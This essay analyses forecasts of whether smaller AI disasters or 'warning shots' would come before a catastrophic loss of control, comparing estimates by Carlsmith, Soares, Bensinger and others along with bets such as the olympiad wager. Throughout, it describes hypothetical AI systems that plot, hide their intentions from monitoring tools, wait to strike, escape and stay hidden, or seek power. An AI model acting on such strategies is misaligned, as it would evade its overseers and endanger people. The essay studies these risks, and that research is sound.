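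This forecast is more specific than a forecast of no warnings, and its early part can be checked. Researchers should catch AI systems scheming crudely, and then catch them less often as the systems improve. But actually fixing the scheming would produce the same decline. Christiano's forecast of many failures followed by a quiet period has the same ambiguity.

Yudkowsky described how careful developers might try to stop an AI from plotting. They would train it not to plot on simple tasks, then check it on harder ones where they could still see a plot. He predicted that the plotting would return during the check. If the developers kept trying new methods, he thought one would eventually pass the check but fail on a still harder task, where failure is fatal.

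How worrying this is depends on how many of the methods really work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 per cent are real cures, that real cures always pass, and that the check catches 80 per cent of the false ones. The chance that the first method to pass is a real cure is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 21%.

With a check that catches 99 per cent of false cures, the chance that a method which passes is a real cure is 84 per cent. But if only one method in a thousand is a real cure, the same check leaves that chance at 9 per cent. One commenter on the exchange made much the same point. He thought most safety researchers would agree with Yudkowsky about the tests if they shared his belief that no available method works, but they don't share it.

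Yudkowsky mentioned a way to keep the plots visible for longer, by not training an AI to predict agents that think about other agents. Training on human writing teaches an AI to do this, because people constantly write about what others are thinking. A system without that training might be a superb engineer and still be worse than a chimpanzee at guessing how its operators would react. By default, he said, it would visibly plot to kill them. This would give people more warning but would not fix the problem.

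A commenter on Shah and Yudkowsky's log worried that records of past failures could teach later models to hide. If developers publish a report on each failure, including what the AI tried and how they caught it, later models will train on those reports. Another commenter replied that reading stories about betrayal is very different from carrying one out, and that an AI strong enough to carry one out could think of it on its own.

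Tallinn accepted that once an AI is hiding its intentions and biding its time, Yudkowsky's forecast has come true for practical purposes. He could easily imagine machine-learning systems plotting openly, because that is an ordinary search for a way to reach a goal in an environment that includes humans. Hiding thoughts from people who have tools to read them seemed to him a different kind of ability, and he could not see how to program even a toy example. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be much harder. If hiding thoughts is hard for AI systems too, operators with good tools would have longer to catch them. But Yudkowsky expected the tools to be poor, in which case training a system out of the bad thoughts they detect would leave the ones they miss.

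Such a system would lose very little by waiting. Toby Ord estimates that the part of the universe that anyone starting from Earth could affect shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year. An AI that wanted all of it would gain from waiting another year if this raised its chance of winning by more than about 0.00000002 percentage points. This calculation ignores the risks from rivals and retraining. Yudkowsky allowed that an AI expecting its developers to erase and replace it might escape early, and that people might then find it on the internet. He warned against relying on this, since a sensible AI would stay hidden after escaping. He also suspected that his own scenarios were biased, and thought that events might start earlier and more chaotically than he could foresee.

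### Whether governments would step in

If developers cannot repair a dangerous system, governments might still make everyone stop. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued about this with Yudkowsky in the same month. Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's view ruled out deep cooperation between the United States and China before AI had caused any disasters. Yudkowsky said that such cooperation had never happened. The best precedent he could think of was the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow set up a direct line between their leaders and avoided steps that might lead to a full nuclear exchange. He treated this as the upper limit of what governments could achieve, and doubted that they could still do as much.

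His leading guess about how governments would react was "They don't." He expected them to prepare about as much as they had for the mortgage crisis of 2007 before any mortgages defaulted. He thought this was more than 50 per cent likely for any single government, such as the American or the British, but wasn't sure it was for governments in general.

If governments did react, Yudkowsky expected them to do exactly the wrong thing in some way nobody could predict. His example was the American drug regulator, the FDA, which stopped hospitals from using their own COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic. In his comments to Tallinn, he added that the disease had killed 600,000 Americans but changed their institutions very little.

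Ngo drew a different lesson from the pandemic, that governments will restrict new technologies at colossal expense to avoid even a small risk of great harm. Yudkowsky called this absurdly optimistic. Ngo replied that it was not his main prediction and that he meant to show how selectively Yudkowsky read the evidence. He asked what could have led anyone to predict that many countries would impose severe lockdowns. Yudkowsky admitted he had not even realised lockdowns were an option. Anyone applying his rule about government incompetence would have failed to predict the pandemic's largest policy response, whether or not it worked well.

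Ngo also asked whether the Cold War would still be the limit after a decade that brought a century's worth of change and made people ten times richer. Yudkowsky did not expect such a decade, and said AI would kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialised. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, so on any ordinary reading that prediction was wrong.

Yudkowsky thought that forecasts should read like sentences from a political history book, which seldom describe governments handling a problem well. Ngo objected in the MIRI thread that this style of pessimism would also have ruled out surviving the Cold War. A commenter on the Tallinn exchange cited the ozone hole and the Y2K computer bug as problems people noticed and dealt with in time. Manufacturers could replace the chemicals that destroy ozone, and programmers could correct the dates, so these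 cases show that institutions can act on a warning when engineers can tell them what to do. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the only solution engineers can offer is to stop, which is much harder to agree on.

### What each of them would expect to see

Soares thought one of the main disagreements was whether there would be a fairly long period in which AI was not yet dangerous and people could learn to align the dangerous kind. The dispute is largely about whether people would fix the problems they saw in earlier systems. Shah and Yudkowsky both expected AI systems to manipulate people before any catastrophe, so neither would have to change his mind if a laboratory caught a system doing so.

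They would disagree about what happened next. Yudkowsky would expect the manipulation to stop after some retraining and return in a more capable model, and this to repeat until a model could conceal it. Shah would expect researchers to learn from each failure and some of their remedies to keep working in stronger models, though he would not be surprised if particular remedies failed.

Yudkowsky named one experiment that might provide early evidence. Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, was trying to teach a language model to avoid describing violence. He said that if its researchers then changed the kind of text enough, they might see what the model had learned instead of "nonviolence". Shah already had about five contrived examples of systems learning something other than what their feedback was meant to teach. He did not think they showed that a more capable system, which understood the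 concepts better, would make the same mistake.

Tallinn would expect open plotting to appear in a laboratory. He thought a laboratory accident was the most likely route to catastrophe, though he was less confident of this than Yudkowsky. He could not yet picture how a system would go from plotting openly to hiding it, so he would learn the most from a documented case of that change.

Ngo did not commit to a forecast of how governments would behave. But if governments imposed restrictions at great cost, he would count that as evidence against Yudkowsky's view of governments, as he had counted the lockdowns. He said the debate had moved him about 15 per cent of the way towards Yudkowsky's position, mostly because of how hard it would be for people to coordinate to ensure that AI was aligned.

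## Stated probabilities, from Carlsmith's report onward

The MIRI conversations contain many forecasts but hardly any probabilities that an AI disaster will come before a decisive failure. Joseph Carlsmith came closer to giving one in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, and made public in April 2021. He asked how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, not what would happen first. But one step of his argument goes from very costly damage to a permanent loss of human control.

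### Six premises that multiply to 5 per cent

Carlsmith calls the systems he worries about APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Strategically aware systems understand what they could gain from power. He estimates the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
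| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
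| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5 per cent and says he would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. When he tried low and high estimates for each premise, the result ranged from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent. His central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. The decimals above are therefore useful only for following the arithmetic.

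The trillion-dollar threshold is in 2021 dollars, and Carlsmith compares it to the damage from about six Hurricane Katrinas. By the figures he cites, the Chernobyl accident would fall below the threshold, at about $770 billion, while COVID-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion.

### From a trillion dollars to disempowerment

Carlsmith's first four estimates imply a 13.5 per cent chance of a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. Premise 5 divides this in two:

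13.5% × 0.4 = 5.4% (the damage goes on to permanent disempowerment)

13.5% × 0.6 = 8.1% (it stops short)

The 8.1 per cent is not the probability that a smaller disaster comes first, because the 5.4 per cent includes catastrophes both with and without an earlier disaster. An AI that killed everyone in an afternoon would do far more than a trillion dollars of damage, satisfying premises 4 and 5 in a single event. Another AI might take control after five years of worsening sabotage, in which case an earlier disaster would come first.

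Let *q* be the share of disempowerment scenarios in which a trillion dollars of damage comes clearly beforehand. The chance that damage on this scale comes either before disempowerment or without it is then

8.1% + 5.4% × *q*,

which is somewhere between 8.1 and 13.5 per cent. Christiano would presumably choose a high value of *q* and Yudkowsky a value near zero, yet both could accept all six of Carlsmith's estimates. The dispute over smaller disasters is mostly about *q*, which Carlsmith does not estimate.

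His threshold also applies to total damage, so it doesn't require any single event that the public would notice. If 50,000 AI agents each quietly diverted $20 million from the companies they work for, the total would be a trillion dollars, but most of the thefts might only appear in an auditor's report.

However, the 13.5 per cent excludes many events that people would call AI disasters. A hospital system that kills hundreds of patients through a dosing error is not seeking power, and neither is a model that helps a terrorist design a pathogen. Either could happen even if one of the first four premises is false.

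Carlsmith gives several reasons why a power-seeking system might not get much power. It may be better than any human at hacking or persuasion but mediocre at other skills it needs. It would be competing with human organisations that have the best available technology, probably including AI that works for them. Large projects are also hard to hide, since a modern chip factory costs billions of dollars and new weapons require laboratories and experiments. These are good reasons to expect some attempts to fail partway, at least if no single system is far ahead of everything else.

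A higher threshold makes premise 4 less likely and premise 5 more likely. Carlsmith puts premise 4 at 65 per cent and premise 5 at 40 per cent, which gives a 26 per cent chance that both are true if the first three are. If he had set the threshold at $10 trillion and put premise 4 at 50 per cent, he would have had to put premise 5 at 52 per cent to keep the same chance of disempowerment. Somebody who read only his estimate for premise 5 would think he had become more pessimistic.

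### Early failures and correction

Carlsmith expects early failures but gives no probability for them. He doubts premise 4 partly because he expects "a good number of warning shots" before any failure that does a trillion dollars of damage, so a failure that large would mean people had not responded adequately to the warnings.

Carlsmith uses "warning shot" to mean misaligned power-seeking that people see and correct in a fairly weak system. This includes behaviour that researchers provoke in a contained test, so it is closer to a precursor than to a visible disaster. In his example of an easy correction, a laboratory notices that an AI has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the AI down. Correction is much harder if the AI has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers.

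Carlsmith finds it plausible that failures would become more severe after these early cases. AI systems might steal money, seize infrastructure or manipulate people on a large scale, and people might still contain them each time. A frightening enough failure could lead to product recalls, new laws or a worldwide ban on some kinds of system. He notes that accidents contributed to large reductions in nuclear power in countries such as the United States. This series of growing disasters is much like the one people associate with Christiano.

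But he thinks relying on such a series would be too optimistic, even if AI progresses gradually. Like Yudkowsky, he warns that retraining may only teach a system to avoid detection, and that warnings may become rarer whether or not alignment has improved. Some developers will go ahead anyway, because they think the risk is low or want the profit.

In a footnote he considers a more extreme possibility, that a system may need much the same understanding to see what it could gain from power as to see what would happen if it were caught. If so, the period of open power-seeking could be very short or never happen, even if AI improves gradually.

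This would explain how gradual progress could produce no warnings, but it isn't clear that the two kinds of understanding arrive together. Carlsmith himself compares the deceptions of early AI systems to the lies of children, which adults easily spot. Children understand what they want from a lie years before they can lie well. AI systems may develop differently, but the comparison suggests a fairly long period of clumsy attempts.

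He also describes two ways correction could fail after early successes. Safe methods may cost more or produce weaker systems, so that careful developers fall behind careless ones. Or some misaligned systems may wait until others have disrupted society, much as in Christiano's cascade.

### Soares and the narrow band

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 77 per cent or more. He reached that figure with a shorter, three-premise version of the argument. When he quickly assigned probabilities to all six of Carlsmith's premises, he chose 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 per cent, which multiply to about 69 per cent. MIRI dates the exchange to September 2021 and describes Soares's comments as a good summary of its leadership's views.

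For premise 5, Soares gives 95 per cent and Carlsmith gives 40. Soares's estimates imply a 73 per cent chance of a trillion dollars of damage, but only a 3.6 per cent chance of such damage without disempowerment. He thinks an AI capable of that much damage is unlikely to be incapable of killing everyone. This is close to the narrow-range argument that Kokotajlo made in 2020.

Soares's main reason is that slightly better thinking can achieve far more. A million hours of work by six-year-olds might be useless for a project that fourteen-year-olds could complete in the same number of hours. He wrote that if AI research takes a long time to get from a rat's ability to a monkey's, it might then pass the dangerous threshold in a weekend. He also argued that an AI with 90 per cent of a design for tiny self-spreading machines would not get 90 per cent of their effect.

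Carlsmith found the comparison with children more convincing than the one with machines. He thought an AI almost able to build such machines could probably do some impressive things, and noted that the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet. According to Bensinger's summary, Soares agreed that an AI with 90 per cent of the design could do "a lot of cool things", but not that it could get 90 per cent of the way to saving the world.

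That reply is weaker when applied to destruction than to rescue. An AI with half-finished nanotechnology may be unable to save the world, but it could plausibly do a trillion dollars of damage. Soares therefore has to assume that AI would either pass through this stage very quickly or have some reason to do nothing during it.

Carlsmith and Soares were also talking about somewhat different systems. Carlsmith's APS systems need to beat the best humans only at some kinds of work. Soares instead considered systems capable of what he called "the Scary Stuff", such as nanotechnology or unlimited hacking, and admitted that this might account for part of the disagreement. If a system can already do those things, few outcomes fall between a trillion dollars of damage and the end of humanity. Carlsmith said that it is harder to tell a story of an AI taking over without those abilities.

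Even so, Carlsmith was sympathetic to the point about the narrow band. He said he had been thinking about changing his estimate for premise 5, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage might be more likely to end in disempowerment than he had assumed.

They also disagreed about whether a disaster would change anything. Soares was already citing COVID-19 as a wasted warning. Carlsmith imagined a rogue AI that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people with biological weapons before humans stop it by shutting down the internet. He expected this to produce research bans and perhaps threats to bomb large computing centres. Soares agreed that such an event might change people's minds, but he didn't expect it to happen, because an AI would have to be dangerous enough to kill 50 million people and still fail to kill everyone.

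### How other reviewers changed the step

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the report, and Carlsmith collected the public reviews in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Most reviewers gave a number for each premise, so the same division is possible for them. The last two columns below are products of their estimates, and no reviewer stated those products directly.

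| Reviewer | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Over $1 trillion of damage | Damage stops short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levinstein | 80% | 50% | 25.4% | 12.7% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 13.5% | 8.1% |
| Lifland | 90% | 80% | 39.5% | 7.9% |
| Nanda | 63% | 64% | 14.3% | 5.2% |
| Tarsney | 40% | 50% | 8.8% | 4.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 5.2% | 4.2% |
| Soares | 95% | 95% | 72.7% | 3.6% |
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 46.8% | 2.3% |
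| Garfinkel | 50% | 30% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Wallace | 95% | 75% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| Anonymous engineer | 10% | 90% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 30% | 0.5% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

The last column is a poor guide to how worried anyone is. Carlsmith and Eli Lifland, a forecaster, both give about an 8 per cent chance of damage that stops short of disempowerment. But Lifland's estimates imply a 32 per cent chance of disempowerment itself, nearly six times Carlsmith's. Soares and Leopold Aschenbrenner also have similar figures there, although Soares thinks humanity will probably lose control and Aschenbrenner puts the chance of catastrophe at half a per cent.

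Premise 5 is not a good measure of pessimism either. The anonymous engineer put it at 90 per cent, almost as high as Soares, but put the overall chance of catastrophe at only 2 per cent. The engineer expected warnings and feedback to prevent trillion-dollar failures, but thought that any failure that did get through would probably go on to disempower humanity.

Kokotajlo gave premise 5 the same 95 per cent as Soares. He noted that much of the optimism about AI depends on warning shots, and that suitable ones could fail to occur in many ways. Aschenbrenner lowered premise 5 to 20 per cent because he thought correction would be fairly easy, unless AI improved explosively or many systems kept up the same deception for a long time. He expected people to have good computer security, control over computing power and help from other AI systems. The philosopher David Thorstad doubted that humans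 would permanently lose power.

Neel Nanda, another AI researcher, suggested making warning shots a separate variable. This would have been useful because Carlsmith's premise 4 combines the chances that early failures happen, that people respond badly to them and that a large failure follows anyway. A reviewer who expects no early failures and one who expects many early failures that people ignore could both put premise 4 at 90 per cent. An anonymous computer scientist also observed that warnings might come from human misuse of AI, which Carlsmith's argument leaves out.

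### Linked premises and the revision above 10 per cent

Soares thought Carlsmith's method made his estimate too low. If people try to sound reasonably uncertain about every step, they tend to assign each one a probability of about a half. Six steps then multiply to 1.6 per cent and three steps to 12.5 per cent, whatever the subject. He argued that people should assign much higher probabilities to the later steps, because whatever made the earlier ones come true probably affects the later ones too.

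Carlsmith replied that some arguments do have many separate parts. To estimate the chance that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, for example, you should multiply the probabilities of the parts. But he agreed that his premises might be linked by fast takeoff, by general incompetence or by Yudkowsky being right about a lot of things.

An invented example shows how such a link affects premises 4 and 5. Suppose that the first three premises are true and the world is equally likely to be easy or hard. In a hard world, there is a 90 per cent chance of a trillion dollars of damage and a 70 per cent chance that it then leads to disempowerment. In an easy world, the chances are 40 and 10 per cent. On average, premise 4 is 65 per cent likely and premise 5 is 40 per cent likely, the same as Carlsmith's estimates. But if the damage happens, the world is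 probably a hard one, and the chance of disempowerment is

(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1) / 0.65 ≈ 52%.

Someone who forgot to allow for this would put premise 5 at 40 per cent when it should be 52. With Carlsmith's other estimates, the correction raises the estimated chance of disempowerment from 5.4 to about 7 per cent and lowers that of a survivable disaster, in which the damage stops short of disempowerment, from 8.1 to about 6.5 per cent. The example doesn't show that Carlsmith made this mistake, since he tried to make his estimates conditional.

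In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate of the total risk had risen above 10 per cent. The note gives no new figures for the separate premises, and the effect on smaller disasters depends on which ones he revised. If he changed only premise 5, he would have had to raise it from 40 to about 78 per cent to reach a total of 10 per cent. The chance that damage stops short of disempowering humanity would then fall from 8.1 to 3 per cent. If he instead raised premise 3 to 78 per cent, because alignment looked harder, that chance would roughly double, to about 16 per cent.

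### Bensinger's estimates

Rob Bensinger gave a more direct answer in an online discussion in 2022. His threshold, a tenth of the September 11 attacks, applied to sudden destruction that people widely believe AI caused. His other reference point was AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. He gave these probabilities:

- 12 per cent that such an event happens at some point
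- 6 per cent that one happens more than six years before AGI destroys or saves the world
- 10 per cent that one happens six years or less before then

The last two add up to 16 per cent, which is possible because both could happen. Taken literally, the figures imply a 4 per cent chance of both an early event and a late one. The chance of a late event would be two in three after an early one, compared with about 6 per cent otherwise. Bensinger may not have intended this, and he called his probabilities "super unreliable". But the higher chance after an early event would make sense if that event showed that he was wrong about what kind of world he was living in.

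Bensinger's threshold is far lower than Carlsmith's. About 300 deaths, valued at $10 million each, roughly the figure American regulators use, amount to a loss of $3 billion, less than a three-hundredth of Carlsmith's threshold. Bensinger also did not require misalignment, so an accident or a terrorist attack would count if people blamed AI, but a disaster that AI secretly caused would not.

With such a broad definition, 12 per cent is a very low estimate. It requires that almost no AI error or AI-assisted attack becomes a well-known mass killing before AGI settles humanity's future. That is more likely if AGI arrives soon, because there would be less time for such events. He expected other people at MIRI to give totally different numbers, and said he wouldn't want to depend on a plan that assumed warning shots would or would not happen.

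He separately considered whether a warning shot would help. He imagined that AGI was due in 2050, with a 1 per cent chance of a good outcome, and that a warning shot happened in 2023. He gave an 85 per cent chance that it would have no major effect, 12 per cent that it would make things a lot worse and 3 per cent that it would make them a lot better. He worried, among other things, that people might decide the real danger was limited systems like the one that had just failed, and stop listening to anyone who warned about AGI.

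### The estimates side by side

The table below includes the probabilities from the 2020 exchange and a forecast by a commenter in another online discussion, who gave a 75 per cent chance of at least one warning shot. The commenter expected some significant warning shots even in a fairly fast takeoff, but with less time to react.

| Who and when | Event | Conditions | Number | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
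| Christiano, 2020 | All AI systems want to take over, so a failed attempt is the only frightening event people could see first | None stated | 10–20% | The kind of world, not an event |
| Kokotajlo, 2020 | An AI with little to gain from waiting tries to take over, gets part of the way and loses | None stated | About 5% | Occurrence |
| Shah, 2020 | AI does major damage that is huge news | No sudden jump in ability, and the problem still unsolved when AI could do this | 60% | Occurrence |
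| Shah, 2020 | AI tries to take over the world and fails | The same | 20% | Occurrence |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Misaligned AI does over $1 trillion of damage in total but doesn't permanently disempower humanity | By 2070 | 8.1% (calculated) | Occurrence |
| Soares, 2021 | The same | By 2070 | 3.6% (calculated) | Occurrence |
| Bensinger, 2022 | People blame AI for a sudden disaster at least a tenth as bad as September 11 | At any time before AGI settles the outcome | 12% | Occurrence |
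| Commenter, undated | At least one warning shot | None stated | 75% | Occurrence |
| Bensinger, 2022 | A warning shot makes things a lot better | It happens in 2023, with AGI due in 2050 | 3% | Effect |
| Bensinger, 2022 | A warning shot makes things a lot worse | The same | 12% | Effect |
| Commenter, undated | Warning shots turn a doomed world into a flourishing one | The world is doomed without them | 0.66% | Occurrence and effect together |

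The commenter got 0.66 per cent by multiplying four probabilities: a 75 per cent chance of a warning shot, a 50 per cent chance that people worried about AI would have a good plan for it, a 35 per cent chance that they would have enough influence to carry the plan out, and a 5 per cent chance that this would make the difference. So the commenter thought a warning shot was likely but very unlikely to save anyone. Someone who saw only the 0.66 per cent might conclude that the commenter thought a warning shot was unlikely. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* also asks about the chance of a "successful" warning shot, which has to be lower than the chance of any warning shot.

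Bensinger put the chance of a warning shot at 12 per cent and, coincidentally, gave the same figure for the chance that a warning shot would do serious harm if one occurred.

The dated estimates all come from 2020 to 2022, when few AI systems could act for long without human help. Some of these people have probably changed their minds since.

People who agree can appear to disagree when their estimates use different thresholds and conditions. Suppose that two people accept all of Shah's estimates and think there is a 25 per cent chance that his conditions hold. For simplicity, suppose they also think that neither major damage nor a failed takeover will happen otherwise. One says there is a 60 per cent chance that AI will do major damage, meaning the chance if Shah's conditions hold. The other says there is a 5 per cent chance of a failed takeover, meaning the overall chance, because 0.25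 × 0.2 = 0.05. The first number is twelve times the second, though the two people agree about AI. Kokotajlo also gave about 5 per cent, but for one particular kind of failed takeover and without Shah's conditions, so he and Shah may have disagreed less than it appears from their figures of 5 and 20 per cent.

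## The bets, and why few concern disasters

Nobody staked anything on the probabilities above. People who bet have a reason to be careful, and they have to agree in advance on what would prove them wrong.

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a bet during their 2021 debates over takeoff speeds. In the log of that search by Christiano and colleagues, Christiano offers to bet on any event Yudkowsky names, preferably in AI. Yudkowsky replies that he can't think of one on which Christiano would have strong opinions, and that he has none to offer himself because he finds most of the future unpredictable. They tried machine translation, but they agreed that it would soon be good and that nobody would make much money from it.

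### The olympiad bet

They finally disagreed about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school students have nine hours over two days to solve six problems. In February 2022, Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The bet was on whether an AI built before the contest would win a gold medal under the students' time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8 per cent and Yudkowsky put it above 16 per cent. Yudkowsky never raised his figure, so Christiano later treated it as exactly 16. Christiano also gave a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth, but Yudkowsky gave no figure for that. They staked no money, and the winner would get "epistemic credit", meaning that people should give his views more weight.

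Shortly before the 2025 contest, traders on the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* put the chance at 45 per cent. Christiano had posted detailed rules there for when he would concede. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, but not a result chosen as the best of a hundred full attempts.

In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced a score of 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), the olympiad's graders marked Google's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its answers. Both systems solved the first five problems but not the sixth. A commenter under Christiano's post reports that the market resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming". Yudkowsky therefore won the bet, though Christiano was right to doubt that AI would solve the hardest problem.

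### How far the result should move an observer

The ratio of the two probabilities gives the most that the result can count for. After a gold medal,

odds on Yudkowsky's view = earlier odds × (0.16 / 0.08).

An observer who had thought the two views equally likely would now give Yudkowsky's a probability of 67 per cent. An observer who had given Christiano's view 80 per cent would lower that to 67 per cent. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour, and the first observer would have raised the probability of Christiano's view only from 50 to 52 per cent.

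Even a factor of two is too large. One commenter suggested increasing Yudkowsky's weight by about 5 per cent instead of doubling it, and Christiano agreed that observers needn't follow the formula. Yudkowsky and Christiano had each thought about the question for a few hours at most, so their numbers may reflect hunches about olympiad problems more than theories of AI. Suppose there is a one in four chance that the gap came from their theories, and that otherwise both theories imply 12 per cent. The ratio is then 0.13 / 0.11, or about 1.2, and an observer who gave Yudkowsky's theory a weight of 50 per cent would raise it to 54 per cent.

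Christiano explained his 8 per cent on Manifold before the contest, and his explanation supports a small update. He thought he had overestimated the difficulty of tasks in a field he knew well, although he added that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals reveal little about progress in AI's abilities, because the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* finds the methods more significant than the medals, because both companies used general language models and OpenAI said it had done little work specific to the olympiad. Those methods are a good reason to expect faster progress, but the two men hadn't bet on which methods would be used.

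### From medals to disasters

Christiano had said in advance that losing the bet might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent, or somewhat less if the AI failed on the hardest problems. That update is the bet's most direct connection to smaller disasters. If, to use invented numbers, the chance of a visible disaster before a decisive failure is 80 per cent in a gradual takeoff and 20 per cent in a fast one, Christiano's full update would lower the overall chance from 62 to 50 per cent. Somebody who thinks the chance is the same at either speed wouldn't change their estimate, and the olympiad provides no evidence about who is right, because a gold medal doesn't show whether a model would steal, whether it would wait, or whether anyone would notice.

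Christiano also warned that the bet barely tested his belief that progress is smooth where many people are working, because few had invested in AI that proves theorems. He offered another bet that would have tested more of his view, giving a 25 per cent chance to four consecutive years of automation-driven economic growth above 10 per cent before 2045. But he noted that Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

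### Betting on the end of the world

People have bet on extinction by having the skeptic pay first. In January 2017, the economist Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 (Caplan 2017). Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if misaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface on that date. He would therefore win even if an AI killed seven billion people and left the rest, so the bet doesn't distinguish between a disaster short of extinction and no disaster at all.

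Doubling $100 over 13 years takes a real return of about 5.5 per cent a year, and Caplan described the wager as mainly a bet that interest rates would stay below that. If Yudkowsky could otherwise earn 2 per cent, he would break even at a 35 per cent chance of doom:

100 × 1.02^13 ≈ 129 = 200 × (1 − 0.35).

But his acceptance doesn't show that he thought doom at least that likely. In the comments, he said he had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and that he wanted to exploit Caplan's luck to save the world. He said the bet was not necessarily a strong statement of what he believed. The economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, since a mortgage also goes unpaid if the world ends. Anyone who can borrow from a bank at less than 5.5 per cent above inflation would do better to do that than to take the bet, however likely they think doom is.

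The same objection came up over a larger bet. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes how Vasco Grilo gave €10,000 in 2024 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, Colbourn owes Grilo €20,000 plus inflation, a return of about 21 per cent a year. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) sums up the method as "The optimist prepays the pessimist." Commenters told Colbourn to take out a loan instead. He answered that banks wouldn't lend to him because his income was irregular, and that he mainly wanted to show how serious he was. He has since accepted a smaller bet on Caplan's original terms, $250 against $500 in 2030.

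If the optimist pays up front, the pessimist doesn't have to collect after extinction, but the optimist then has to trust someone who expects to be dead before the debt is due. Colbourn offered his house as security and was told that such a contract probably couldn't be enforced.

### Bets that come close

Nobody seems to have published a personal bet on an AI-caused disaster of a stated size, although one could easily exist in a comment thread or a private message. Bets on capability are much easier to find. For example, *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a cash bet on the same event that Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on.

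Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes the bet that comes closest to specifying the size of a disaster. Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise he pays $1,000, so he breaks even if the chance of winning is one in six. A fall by half would be far worse than any in modern economic history; world output fell only about 3 per cent in 2020. The terms don't require AI to be the cause, and Karnofsky would collect the same amount for a boom. The bet is cancelled if either man dies before it is settled, and a disaster of that size might kill one of them.

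Another wager comes closer to the dispute. A reader commented under Caplan's 2017 post that he had given Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and would get back $1,000 plus inflation if somebody creates a misaligned superintelligence and the world survives. Yudkowsky was in effect giving odds of a hundred to one that nobody would survive such a system, and the reader would be alive to collect if he won. But he would win even if the system did no damage, for example if it stayed on a server and harmed no one.

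### Terms for a bet on precursors

A bet on any AI disaster would mostly test whether AI systems make serious errors, which both sides can accept. To separate them, the event has to be one that only a misaligned system would cause. The terms might look like this:

| Term | Draft |
|---|---|
| Event | An AI system does harm in pursuit of an aim that neither its developer nor its user gave it, and hides what it is doing or resists being stopped |
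| Damage | At least 300 deaths, or $10 billion of direct losses in 2026 dollars, within 30 days |
| Cause | The judges think it at least 75 per cent likely that the harm would not have happened without the system's own choices. Plain errors and deliberate human misuse don't count |
| Deadline | Three years after AI first does a tenth of the paid work that people did on computers in 2026. If AI hasn't reached that point by the end of 2036 and no such disaster has happened, both sides get their money back |
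| Judges | Each side picks one, and those two pick a third. None may work for an AI developer |

The number of deaths is about the same as Bensinger's threshold of 300. The sum of money is higher than the equivalent of 300 deaths, because ordinary software failures already cost billions. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which did not involve AI, cost large American companies about $5 billion.

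The deadline depends on how much work AI does because a decade without disasters would prove nothing if AI did very little work in it. Shah attached a similar condition to his estimates in 2020. Such terms are hard to write even with fixed numbers. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* uses three revenue thresholds and still says that something other than a crash could trigger most definitions of one.

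The rule on cause is the weakest part of the bet. Shah's AI restaurant cashier would not count even if it bankrupted the chain, because it hides nothing, though he would call it a precursor. The judges would also need the system's logs, which the developer may not want to share if it is facing lawsuits. A disaster that nobody can trace to an AI system does not count, so the side that expects disasters should ask for better odds.

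### Why winning is worth so little

Suppose a buyer who expects disasters puts the chance of this event at 60 per cent, and a seller who expects none puts it at 10. They agree on a price of $35 for a contract that pays $100 if the event happens. If the seller could always collect, he would expect to gain 0.9 × 35 − 0.1 × 65 = $25.

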